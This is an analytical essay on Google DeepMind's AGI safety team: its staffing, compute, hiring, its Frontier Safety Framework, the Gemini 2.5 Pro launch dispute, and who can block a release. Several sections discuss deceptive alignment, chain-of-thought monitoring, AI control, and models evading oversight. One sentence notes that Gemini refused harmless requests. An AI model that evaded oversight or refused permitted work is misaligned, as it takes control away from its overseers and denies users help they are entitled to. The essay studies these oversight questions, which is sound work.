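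In 2024 Pichai argued that people who work on responsible AI should be close to the models, and the staff who objected in 2026 made much the same argument. Google may have had good reasons to change its mind, since a team outside the laboratory is under less pressure to please the people whose models it tests. But if the staff were also right to fear for their independence, they stood to lose access without becoming freer to criticize. The move is weak evidence about the standing of alignment research, because the press accounts don't list ASAT or Gemini Safety among the teams that had to leave.

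### Dragan's move to post-training

Shah told 80,000 Hours that Dragan "started out as the head of safety" but had since become one of the people leading Gemini's post-training. She therefore changed jobs between August 2024, when ASAT's members named her as head of the whole organization, and early December 2025. Her July 2025 talk doesn't narrow this down, because making Gemini useful and safe could describe either job.

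It is also unclear who took over Dragan's safety duties. Wiblin introduced Shah as head of AGI alignment and safety, but Shah had helped lead ASAT since at least 2024, and that title doesn't cover Gemini Safety or Voices of All in Alignment. Shah also still called Dragan his manager and said he would take an objection about a model to her. She may have kept her safety teams and added post-training, or handed over some of those teams. Shah's phrase "started out as" suggests she had left her old job, but he was speaking off the cuff.

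There is a good case that the move helped alignment research. A safety change has to compete with Gemini's many other requirements, which is much easier when one of the people in charge of post-training spent her career on alignment. She can quickly spot a workable proposal and knows which other requirements are flexible. Shah said the job gave her "a significant amount of influence and power".

Co-leading post-training also gave Dragan more to lose from a delay. Recommending that a model be held back is part of a head of safety's job, but as co-lead she would also be holding back her own team's work, on which the company will judge her. She also has to care about everything else Gemini must do well, which may crowd out more distant risks when she is busy. Even if her views haven't changed, she would have less time for safety and would hear more often from colleagues who wanted to ship.

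Shah is well placed to judge his manager's influence, but he was talking about her publicly, so his praise shouldn't count for too much. His description of the reporting line is more useful. If the head of ASAT takes his concerns to a leader of post-training, alignment researchers have a direct route into the part of Google DeepMind that shapes Gemini, though that leader is also responsible for getting Gemini finished.

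The move probably made it easier for alignment researchers to change Gemini and harder for them to delay it. The gain is more certain because post-training shapes how the model behaves, whereas the loss depends on how Dragan acts under pressure and on whether another senior manager now works only on safety. If there is such a manager, alignment research clearly gained overall, but if not, Google DeepMind had a full-time head of safety for less than two years.

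## Staff and compute, 2023 to 2026

In August 2024, members of ASAT published the team's growth rates, and one of them gave a range for its size when a reader asked. Those numbers are still the best public evidence of how many people at Google DeepMind work on severe risks from advanced AI.

### The team up to August 2024

By its own count, ASAT grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% between January and August 2024, so it nearly doubled in 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). The team member said that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who counts as part of the team. Dividing that range by 1.9 suggests that the team had roughly 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022.

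This estimate assumes that the team's boundary didn't change. The member had picked one boundary for the growth rates, acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary, and expected other boundaries to give similar results. The results may differ, though, because ASAT was formed from two older teams during those months. If Google moved in people who already worked on safety elsewhere in the company, they would count as growth without being new hires.

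Around 2022, Krakovna estimated that the two older teams had 20 to 25 staff, which is within the calculated range. Multiplying her figures by 1.9 gives 38 to 48, which is within the range for August 2024. Insiders made both estimates, but about two years apart and for different reasons, so the rough size of the team is probably right.

ASAT grew by 39% in 2023, or about 6 to 10 people, and by 37% in under eight months of 2024, or about 8 to 14 people. The percentages are high partly because the team was small. The 2023 growth came despite layoffs at Google early that year, which reached its responsible AI team. Growth was faster in 2024, at an annual pace of roughly 60%.

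The count excludes people working on the harms of current models and on adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attacks), so it would leave out most of Gemini Safety. Google's whole safety effort is therefore larger than 30 to 50 people, perhaps much larger.

### ASAT's share of the laboratory

The workforce-data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. It is unclear whether the 2023 figure includes everyone who came from Google Brain. If it doesn't, the laboratory grew less than the figures suggest.

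If the laboratory's size in August 2024 was between those two numbers, ASAT made up between 0.7% and 2.6% of it. The range is wide because both ASAT's headcount and the laboratory's are uncertain, but even 2.6% is a small share. ASAT's share of research staff must have been higher, since many of the laboratory's employees aren't researchers. At that size, most of the people building Gemini would rarely have met someone from ASAT at work. A low share doesn't prove neglect, since nobody knows how many people the problem needs.

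Shah has cited spending as better evidence of the company's commitment. He told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind had paid for an AGI safety team since before he joined, though it had no need to. In February 2025 he said he was "pretty unsure" whether Google or Open Philanthropy, a foundation among the largest funders of AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety. He counted only the running costs of the Google team motivated by AGI safety, leaving out related research by other teams, AI governance work and support for outside testers. He also excluded Open Philanthropy's two largest AI grants, of $55 million and $30 million, because he thought neither was for technical safety research.

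He had only skimmed the foundation's list of grants and gave no figure for Google, so the comparison is rough. It is also less flattering to Google than it first appears, because one of the richest companies in the world could easily afford to match a charitable foundation's spending on one research field.

Headcount also excludes some of the labour that ASAT directs. About ten of its members were doing substantial mentoring in early 2025, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and his ASAT colleague Seb Farquhar counted more than 70 pieces of outside work that the team had advised on in two years. The outside researchers may well have outnumbered the team, but they don't have an employee's access to Gemini, so they can contribute to the published research more easily than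 to the product.

### The claim that compute is not the problem

While recruiting in February 2025, Shah wrote that none of ASAT's projects was short of compute and that he didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. He said more compute would help a little, but the team was limited far more by its number of people. He guessed that, for increases of up to 25%, a given percentage increase in people would have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in compute.

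Shah's guess implies that a given percentage increase in people would raise ASAT's impact about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. For example, if 10% more people would let the team achieve 5% more, 10% more compute would let it achieve only about 0.5% more. In a simple economic model, the team's impact is proportional to P^a × C^b, where P is the number of people and C is the amount of compute, and Shah's guess means that a is about ten times b.

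The guess compares percentages, so whether Google should spend its next dollar on staff or compute also depends on how much the team already spends on each. If ASAT's compute cost a tenth as much as its staff, an extra dollar would do equal good spent on either. If the two cost the same, the dollar would do ten times as much good spent on staff.

The guess also doesn't show how much compute ASAT has. Researchers choose projects partly by what they can run, so a team with few chips might drift towards work that needs few chips and then truthfully report no shortage. Shah's account of his priorities is some evidence against this. He said he favoured research that used the advantages of a large laboratory, including projects that need a lot of compute. He would be unlikely to encourage such projects if the team couldn't get the chips for them.

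Outsiders can't check the compute claim, even from ASAT's papers, which describe the experiments the team ran but not those it gave up on. Shah also had a reason to reassure people, since he wanted them to apply. But anyone who joined would have found out within weeks if he was wrong, and ASAT recruits from a small field where people talk to one another. The narrow claim that no project was short of compute in early 2025 is probably true.

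Having enough compute is limited evidence of the team's standing, because 30 to 50 people can only use so many chips, and supplying them may take very little from the people training Gemini. A harder test would come if safety research needed a large share of the company's compute. Shah told 80,000 Hours that if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, they should be able to speed up alignment research too, provided a company is willing to devote compute to it. Google would then have to choose between running its AI researchers on alignment and running them on making Gemini more capable. Nothing ASAT has published shows which Google would choose.

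By July 2026 the team was still describing its compute as "substantial". Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the answers from 2025 mostly still held, but didn't say which ones no longer did.

### Bureaucracy and infrastructure

Google has a reputation among safety researchers for being slow. In February 2025 Shah conceded that this was partly true but thought people greatly exaggerated it. He wrote that the bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things for silly reasons, and that the team took important cases to someone more senior. Individual researchers didn't run into this often. Delay was the larger problem, but he considered it tolerable because people could work on another project while they waited. As evidence he pointed to the team's output per person, which he thought was at least as good as that of rival labs.

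Shah's argument works well for research, because someone waiting two months for a paper to be approved can start the next one. It works less well for anything with a deadline. A safety measure that arrives after a model's launch is too late for the period when it was needed, even if its developer worked on other things in the meantime. Shah was answering a question about productivity, so he had no particular reason to address this, but timing matters more for the team's influence on Gemini than for its influence on other researchers.

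Shah also said that experiments at Google DeepMind took longer to repeat than those in his doctoral research, and that the software libraries were more often broken. The main reason was that Google built its systems for computations spread across huge numbers of chips, which makes them clumsy for a small model that fits on one. He said Google makes everything "medium hard", including things that are normally easy and things that are normally impossible. The company also reuses tools designed for running products, some of which make little sense for research, though he said it was investing in better ones.

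Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has specialists in every layer of the system built on them, so when something broke, there was nearly always a team that could help. ASAT also had a few engineers who maintained tools for its researchers. The team tried to use outside infrastructure for small experiments, at least in the early stages.

These conditions gave ASAT another reason to prefer large experiments, which few academics could attempt. They may also have worsened the team's staff shortage, since researchers struggling with software have less time for research.

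### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

The team's February 2025 hiring round was open to applicants without doctorates. The team planned to hire engineers first, then a more even mix of engineers and scientists. Most of the posts could be based in London, San Francisco or Mountain View. Shah expected it to be the only public round that year. The team also advertised posts in a new group that would use knowledge of models' internal workings to make products safer.

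In December 2025 Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team was hiring "quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI". It was looking for one engineer to test models for dangerous capabilities and write the frontier safety report. Google DeepMind's security team was separately hiring engineers for AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned. These engineers would work closely with ASAT but not belong to it.

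Part of the trouble was that AI tools had made it easy to produce applications in bulk. Screening them had become so tedious that Shah expected to hold fewer open hiring rounds. The year before, his team had added a test to catch applications written by language models, but it also flagged about 5% of human applicants. He doubted that he could design a new test without many more false positives.

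Tedious screening can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI must have had the same problem and were hiring faster. Google may have approved few new posts, or the team may have set a high bar. Shah may also have wanted to grow slowly. In February he had warned that if a team expanded by more than 25% in a short time, each additional person could do more harm than good. For a team of 30 to 50, that would mean 8 to 12 recruits. ASAT had grown by more than that in the first eight months of 2024, so he may have been speaking from experience. Slow hiring would suggest that Google valued alignment research less than the team did only if the company had imposed the limit, and Shah didn't say whether it had.

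Seven months later ASAT held another open hiring round after all. Farquhar and Shah invited applications for several roles across all the team's research areas, mainly in San Francisco and London. One vacancy, listed on the Effective Altruism jobs board, was for a research engineer in London whose work would include helping product teams apply safety research. Applicants could use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expected that most people who refused to use them would fail. The process usually took at least two months, and very few candidates would reach the last stage.

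Revelio Labs counted 234 open jobs across Google DeepMind as a whole in 2026, 61.5% more than in 2025, so the July hiring round doesn't by itself show that alignment had become a higher priority. The laboratory was also losing people to its rivals. Fortune (2026) attributed this partly to low morale and partly to the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public. Those two companies also compete with ASAT for safety researchers, and Google, whose shares already trade publicly, can't offer the same chance of a windfall.

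### The missing headcount

ASAT appears to have published no headcount since August 2024. Shah and Farquhar summarized nearly two years of research without saying how many people had done it, and the accompanying recruitment notice didn't give a number either.

A new figure would be hard to compare with the old one. By July 2026 Google had spread the work of ASAT's Frontier Safety half across many teams. If some of ASAT's staff moved with that work, the team could have shrunk while the number of people at Google working on severe risks rose. ASAT could also have grown quickly and still become a smaller part of the laboratory.

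DIGITIMES put the AI responsibility team at roughly 90 people, which is between two and three times ASAT's size in August 2024.

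## The Frontier Safety Framework: a small team writes a policy for all of Google

The Frontier Safety Framework describes how Google looks for severe risks in its most capable models and what it does when it finds them. In August 2024, members of ASAT, which then had 30 to 50 people, wrote that they had led the strategy for the whole company. That would be a lot of influence for a small team, though how much depends on what the policy requires of Google. Critics have argued since the first version that it requires very little.

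### How the framework works

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current edition, covers four kinds of risk. Three are forms of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behavior on important matters. The fourth combines misalignment with the automation of AI research, because a model that greatly speeds up AI development could leave society less able to manage the risks.

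For each kind of risk, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capability it would need to do so, called a critical capability level. There are five of these levels, one for each kind of misuse and two for AI research. A model reaches the lower research level once people have used it to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. It reaches the higher one when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

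Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each level. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a determined user would. For the research levels, Google can also look at the pace of its own work, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder to automate AI research.

Google tests its models only at intervals, so it sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next test. In 2024 it aimed to test again whenever a model's "effective compute" (a combined measure of size, data, computing and better algorithms) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A model was supposed to stay below the alert threshold only if it was more than one such interval away from the critical level. Google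 has since dropped the sixfold and three-month figures.

Google has two kinds of protection for a model that reaches a critical level. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Google grades these measures on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organization. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing accounts, make a released model harder to misuse. Google's staff must also write a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

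### The weapons level as an example

A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help compared with having no generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and a model made it one percentage point more likely, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths. Google doesn't say how much harm is "severe", so an outsider can't tell whether 1,000 expected deaths would be enough to reach the level.

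If a new Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for this level, Google's staff assess how close the model is to the level, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. If the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to move the threshold. If it has reached the level, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second security level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google doesn't recommend stronger security because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. This overlooks the possibility that a more skilled thief would steal the weights and publish them.

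Staff then build safeguards, test them with attacks, and write the safety case. Google releases the model only if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. That body can consider what other companies' models already do. If a rival's public model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, Google can judge that its own release adds little danger. This is reasonable for a single launch, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

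In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for the same weapons, covering harm that is "significant but not severe". Models that reach it go through a lighter version of the process, without a safety case. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a reviewer at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the earlier warning but complained that Google doesn't explain the difference between significant and severe.

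### Four versions in two years

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, defined seven critical levels covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It also described five grades of security and four of deployment protection, but didn't match them to the critical levels, so readers couldn't tell what Google would do if a model reached one. It listed misalignment only as a topic for future versions.

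Google filled much of this gap in February 2025. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended a security level for each misuse threshold and asked for a safety case before general release. It also added a section on "deceptive alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The section described two levels. At the first, a model would understand its situation and avoid basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out its undermining human control. For this level, Google proposed having software monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. At the second level, this monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google proposed only further research.

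Shah and Farquhar say this made Google the first company with a section on misalignment in such a policy. The claim depends on their distinction between misalignment and a model's ability to act autonomously or to automate AI research.

The third version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Google also began to require approval for large internal deployments of models that had reached a research level, a useful change given Shah's view that a misaligned model could do more harm inside the company than outside. But Google weakened the section on misalignment, calling it "illustrative only" and giving no criteria for accepting the risk. It now described monitoring as "one possible mitigation" for the first level, after calling it an effective one in February.

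Version 3.1, in April 2026, partly reversed this. Google turned the first misalignment level, in nearly the same words, into a tracked level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. This made misalignment part of the regular process, though in the lower tier. Google dropped the second level, at which monitoring fails. A model could therefore become very good at evading oversight without reaching any critical level, as long as it didn't also greatly speed up AI research. The GovAI reviewer thought the new tracked level was arguably the most important one to get right, but found its definition vague.

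This was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed that model against both critical and tracked levels.

### Who approves the risk

In February 2025, Google wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the response plan when a model crossed an alert threshold. It gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the policy. Google didn't say which council would decide in a given case, or what would happen if they disagreed.

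Since September 2025 Google has referred to "the appropriate governance function" without naming any council. This function must accept the remaining risk before an external release. Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance, which consists mostly of assurances that responsibilities are clear. As the GovAI reviewer pointed out, Google doesn't say who can block a deployment. The three councils may still make these decisions, but outsiders can't confirm it. Google doesn't give ASAT a vote in any version, which fits Shah's description of the team's role as advisory.

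### What the framework says about ASAT's standing

While recruiting in February 2025, Shah cited the framework as evidence that Google DeepMind takes AGI safety seriously. He argued that because Google isn't a startup, his team needed more than a quick approval from Hassabis and Legg to publish the policy. The team had to persuade many people elsewhere in the company, who he said would have ignored it if the laboratory hadn't cared about AGI safety.

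The credits support his account of how much persuasion this took. Google thanked 41 people by name in the first version. Shah, Farquhar and Dave Orr were among the eight who developed it, and the contributors included James Manyika, the head of Google Research, and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. The second version credited 47 people.

Shah also pointed out that the first version came before the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. But it came only days before, and the laboratory planned to discuss it there, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar policies. Google's leaders would probably have wanted something to show in Seoul whatever they thought of their alignment researchers, so the timing is weak evidence that Google acted without outside pressure. It is more telling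 that the company let those researchers lead the work when it could have left it to its lawyers and policy staff.

Shah and Farquhar credited the framework with getting Google to start on protections well before it needed them. The early start helped with protections such as probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect things like harmful requests. Probes were hard to add to Gemini because they affect many parts of the system that runs it.

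If the framework also helped ASAT get so many other teams to take on work it had begun, that is a considerable success, though ASAT may have lost some control over the policy as a result. Google credited nobody in version 3.0 or 3.1, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment researchers still write most of it. The weakening of the misalignment section in September 2025 might mean that other departments had gained influence, or that ASAT thought the science too immature for firm criteria.

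### The dispute over commitments

The day after Google published the first version, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a scorecard of AI companies called AI Lab Watch, criticized it for containing no commitments. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, noted that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He found the testing plans reasonable, but thought the policy was too imprecise to commit to because Google hadn't specified which test results would trigger which protections. He wrote that companies should ideally make firm commitments, also describe what they expect to do, and clearly separate the two. He had heard that the safety team had better plans, and hoped that Google's leaders weren't preventing their publication.

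That August, a member of ASAT conceded that the framework contained no commitments. The member defended this by saying that the science was young, that best practice would change, and that what mattered was whether Google did the work. Google had, for example, tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and reported the results.

Google answered part of Stein-Perlman's criticism in version 2.0, when it matched protections to capability levels. Meanwhile, it weakened its language about stopping. In 2024 Google wrote that if a model reached the warning thresholds before protections were ready, "we would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add measures such as more precise tests. By February 2025 the response plan "may involve" a hold. In September the sentence was gone. A month after version 2.0, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed commitments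 to halt development among the features that such policies share. (METR is a group that evaluates AI models.)

Google can still stop a launch under the current text, since no external release is supposed to go ahead without approval. This rule is in one way firmer than in version 2.0, where it covered only general public releases. It now covers external deployments more broadly, though Google can skip the full assessment for small private ones. The larger loss is that the text no longer explicitly mentions pausing development.

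Speaking to 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah defended Google's approach. He said a company that wants to escape a promise made in a blog post will do so, and gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The first version was full of the word "commit", and Anthropic later softened much of the language. Shah thought Anthropic was right to soften it, because research keeps changing which actions are best. He said Google is "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing and asks whether it is ready to keep doing it. He therefore thought Google's first framework gave the public a better idea of what Google would do than Anthropic's policy gave of what Anthropic would do.

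He was right about Anthropic, which later released a third version of its policy that mostly dropped the word "commitment". Anthropic now calls the policy voluntary, and three further revisions took effect between late April and early July 2026. But a promise can be useful even if a company can withdraw it, because outsiders notice when it does. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each recent version, so readers can see what it removed. Google's change log gives only dates for the versions before 3.1. Google dropped its language about holds without breaking a promise, and readers had to compare the documents to find out.

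The claim that Google writes into its policy only what it expects to do is harder to test, but there is some evidence for it. Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026 over safety concerns. The policy allows for this because it treats small releases as less risky.

There is also evidence against Shah's claim. Google dropped its published testing schedule in less than nine months. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was released without a model card, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google had pledged to produce such reports, first to the Biden administration in 2023 and then under a code of conduct adopted by the G7 nations. Those pledges were not part of the framework, but Shah's claim was about anything Google says it is doing.

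A vague policy is also easy to follow. Google can accept less security than the framework recommends for a critical level if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies use for similar models. With exceptions like this, Google could comply with the framework whether it did a lot for safety or very little, so its record of compliance deserves less credit than it would under a stricter policy.

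Shah, who prefers outside audits to promises, said AI Lab Watch was his favorite scorecard, although its author had called Google's framework weak. He was more sympathetic to promises to give auditors access than to other commitments, but still saw problems. For example, tests about weapons involve dangerous information, and outside evaluators may keep secrets less well than Google.

His argument that companies can drop their promises may become less true as governments pass laws. The GovAI reviewer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a separate document to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, while Google apparently had not. If Google relies on the framework to comply with these laws, regulators may be able to hold it to parts of the text. The policy would then be more binding than it was in 2024, but Google's lawyers would also have another reason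 to keep the wording loose.

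## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the power to stop a launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and for three weeks it published nothing about how it had tested the model for safety. Critics, who complained mainly about the missing documents, accused Google of breaking promises to governments. The episode also raises the question of whether anyone working on safety at Google could have stopped the launch.

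### The release and the late documents

Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, a newsletter about AI, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", according to TIME. She said Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and would publish the card at the full launch.

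The word "limited" was hard to justify, because days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and had written on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023, and Jen Gennai said that label was why her reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should launch.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, by which time Google was calling the model a "preview". The card's benchmark scores came from the March version. The card reports that, in automated safety tests, the model's rate of content policy violations was lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 3.6 percentage points for text and 4.2 points for prompts with images. Google left out the rates themselves, so a reader can't tell whether text violations fell from 4% to 0.4% or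 from 40% to 36.4%. Google listed the main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding preachy.

The larger omissions concerned severe risks. Google said its preparations included tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, but it gave no results and mentioned no outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

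On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not enough to make the model dangerous. It now acknowledged outside testers but didn't name them. A longer technical report followed in late June, three months after the first release. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's thresholds for autonomy or deceptive alignment.

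Bankston offered two explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it might have been withholding results until all its users had access. The second seems unlikely, because Google published its severe-risk results while the model was still a preview. The first is possible, since on 2 April the spokesperson mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the framework tests. Google later wrote that it had run the framework tests before release, but this was in the card for the April preview and may have meant that release, not the March one. Slow internal approval of the write-up would explain the delay just as well.

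### The pledges and the lawmakers' letter

Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quoted the terms in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them, and the results of deliberate attacks on the model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. A spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had reneged on its commitments.

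Google has some defense on timing, because the White House terms, as Fortune quoted them, set no deadline. A report five weeks after the release might satisfy the wording, though few people would have read the promise that way when Google made it. Google's defense is weaker on the pledge about outsiders. In April Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, and Google didn't answer. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, called this an explicit violation, but accused Google of breaking only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment.

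The group's British branch then took the complaint to politicians. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, had the signatures of 60 UK lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and three more signed later. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to do three things:

- count a model as deployed once the public can use it
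- set a timetable for publishing safety reports
- name the outside testers of each model and give the dates of their tests

The first request was the most useful, because Google could otherwise postpone its obligations by choosing a different label.

Other companies had also failed to publish safety reports on time. OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool released that February, was 22 days late, as Google's model card had been. xAI had published no report for Grok 4. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

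Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. In a statement also quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), it said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. The lawmakers' campaign had therefore helped draw out an answer that Google had avoided giving in April. That answer supported their complaint, since the government's testers had not checked the model before its public release.

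Google did better on timing with its next major model, Gemini 3. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company published a severe-risk report to accompany the launch and gave the institute early access. The criticism may have contributed to this improvement. None of these accounts of the 2025 dispute mentions an objection from Google's own alignment researchers, so the dispute is poor evidence of what happens when they object.

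### Who approves a release

Google's framework no longer names the body that must accept a model's risks, but the company has named bodies that decide on releases elsewhere. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, it wrote that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed test results and "made release decisions". In February 2026, it wrote that a Launch Review forum approves model releases. The forum may be the council under a new name or a different body. Google doesn't list the members of either in these documents, so outsiders can't tell whether they include alignment researchers. Google also described an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on long-term questions and doesn't approve launches.

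Shah was more direct about his own team in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. The most common audience question was whether the AGI safety team had a hard veto over training or deploying a future AGI. He answered that the team had an advisory role. If he thinks something is wrong, he goes to Dragan, who co-leads Gemini's post-training. If she agrees, she takes the objection one step higher and recommends against launching the model, but Pichai can still overrule the recommendation.

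On this account, Shah's objection needs Dragan's agreement before it becomes a recommendation to anyone above her. He didn't say what he would do if she disagreed. He could presumably take the objection to her superiors himself, but he would lose some goodwill and would need to be very sure. He also didn't give an example of an objection that had gone through every step. Kavukcuoglu has since taken charge of the laboratory, so the steps above Dragan may have changed.

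### The case for and against a veto

Shah rejected the question's assumption that safety researchers are the company's adversaries and need hard power over it. He didn't think a company could work well that way. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information so they can make the right decisions.

There are practical reasons to agree with him. Product teams might hide problems from a colleague who could stop their launch, and alignment researchers need those teams' cooperation to change Gemini. A veto might also fail to stop a launch. Shah argues that companies under enough pressure get around fixed rules, and a chief executive determined to launch could replace whoever held the veto.

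But good information helps only if the person receiving it is willing to act on it. Pichai answers for Google's profits, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Shah's advice to think of AI companies as apathetic weakens his argument, because a busy, apathetic company is likely to overlook sound advice. A veto could also influence decisions without being used. If product teams knew alignment researchers could block a release, some would consult the researchers earlier instead of hiding problems.

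Shah's argument is most convincing for everyday disagreements, in which a safety team may be wrong and has to weigh its concerns against Gemini's many other requirements. It is much less convincing for the situation the audience had in mind, a future AGI that the team believes is unsafe. Google could give the team a veto over severe risks alone, which would rarely interfere with product work.

Shah does want AI companies to be held accountable, preferably by outside experts with good access. When Wiblin compared this with the way central banks monitor commercial banks, Shah called it "almost exactly the kind of model" he would want. Bank supervisors can give orders as well as advice, so the comparison implies that someone other than the chief executive should sometimes be able to say no. Shah was unsure whether even audits were feasible in the current political climate, and until they are,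 the argument for an internal veto is stronger than he allows.

### The tests that can block a launch

Shah says Google won't release a model that does badly enough on its tests for present harms, such as inciting violence, so those tests come closer to a veto than his team does.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card describes part of the procedure. People outside the team developing the model run what Google calls assurance evaluations. They give the developers a broad summary of the findings but keep the prompts secret so that the developers can't train the model to pass those tests without making it safer. The Responsibility and Safety Council considered the results when it decided on the release.

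This design is sensible and gives the evaluators some independence from the people who want to ship. But Google gives no pass mark in the card, and Shah named no model that had failed. He said that "sufficiently bad" results would stop a launch, which leaves a lot of discretion to whoever judges them. The tests also cover few of the risks that ASAT exists to study. They show that Google accepts the idea of a test that stops a launch, at least for harms that it can count and that would quickly embarrass it.

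### Whether severe-risk tests must come before every launch

Shah doesn't think every launch needs fresh tests for severe risks, because short launch schedules encourage quick tests. He said his colleagues could push for more time, but not an unlimited amount, and could probably run better tests if they had longer.

He sees little benefit to offset this drawback, as long as progress is steady and Google sets its alarm well below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on a hacking test, Google sets its alarm at 60, and scores have been rising by 5 points a month. If a model scored 50 a month ago, its successor should score about 55. Even if progress were twice as fast, it would score 60, still 20 points short of dangerous.

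Tests before a public release also do little about misaligned models inside Google, where Shah expects the greater danger. He makes an exception for tests of a model's tendencies, which Google has to run before launch if its safety argument depends on the model not having bad goals. He told Wiblin that for misalignment and internal use, Google would probably rely on AI control instead, arguing that the model couldn't do much damage even if it had bad goals.

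The argument about steady progress is reasonable for overall capability. Shah supports it partly with work he did with the research group Epoch AI, which combined many benchmarks into a single measure and found that it had risen steadily. But an average can rise smoothly while one skill jumps, and Google's thresholds concern particular skills such as hacking, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved significantly. A wide enough margin would allow for such jumps, but Google has dropped its published testing intervals, so outsiders can't easily judge whether its margin is sufficient.

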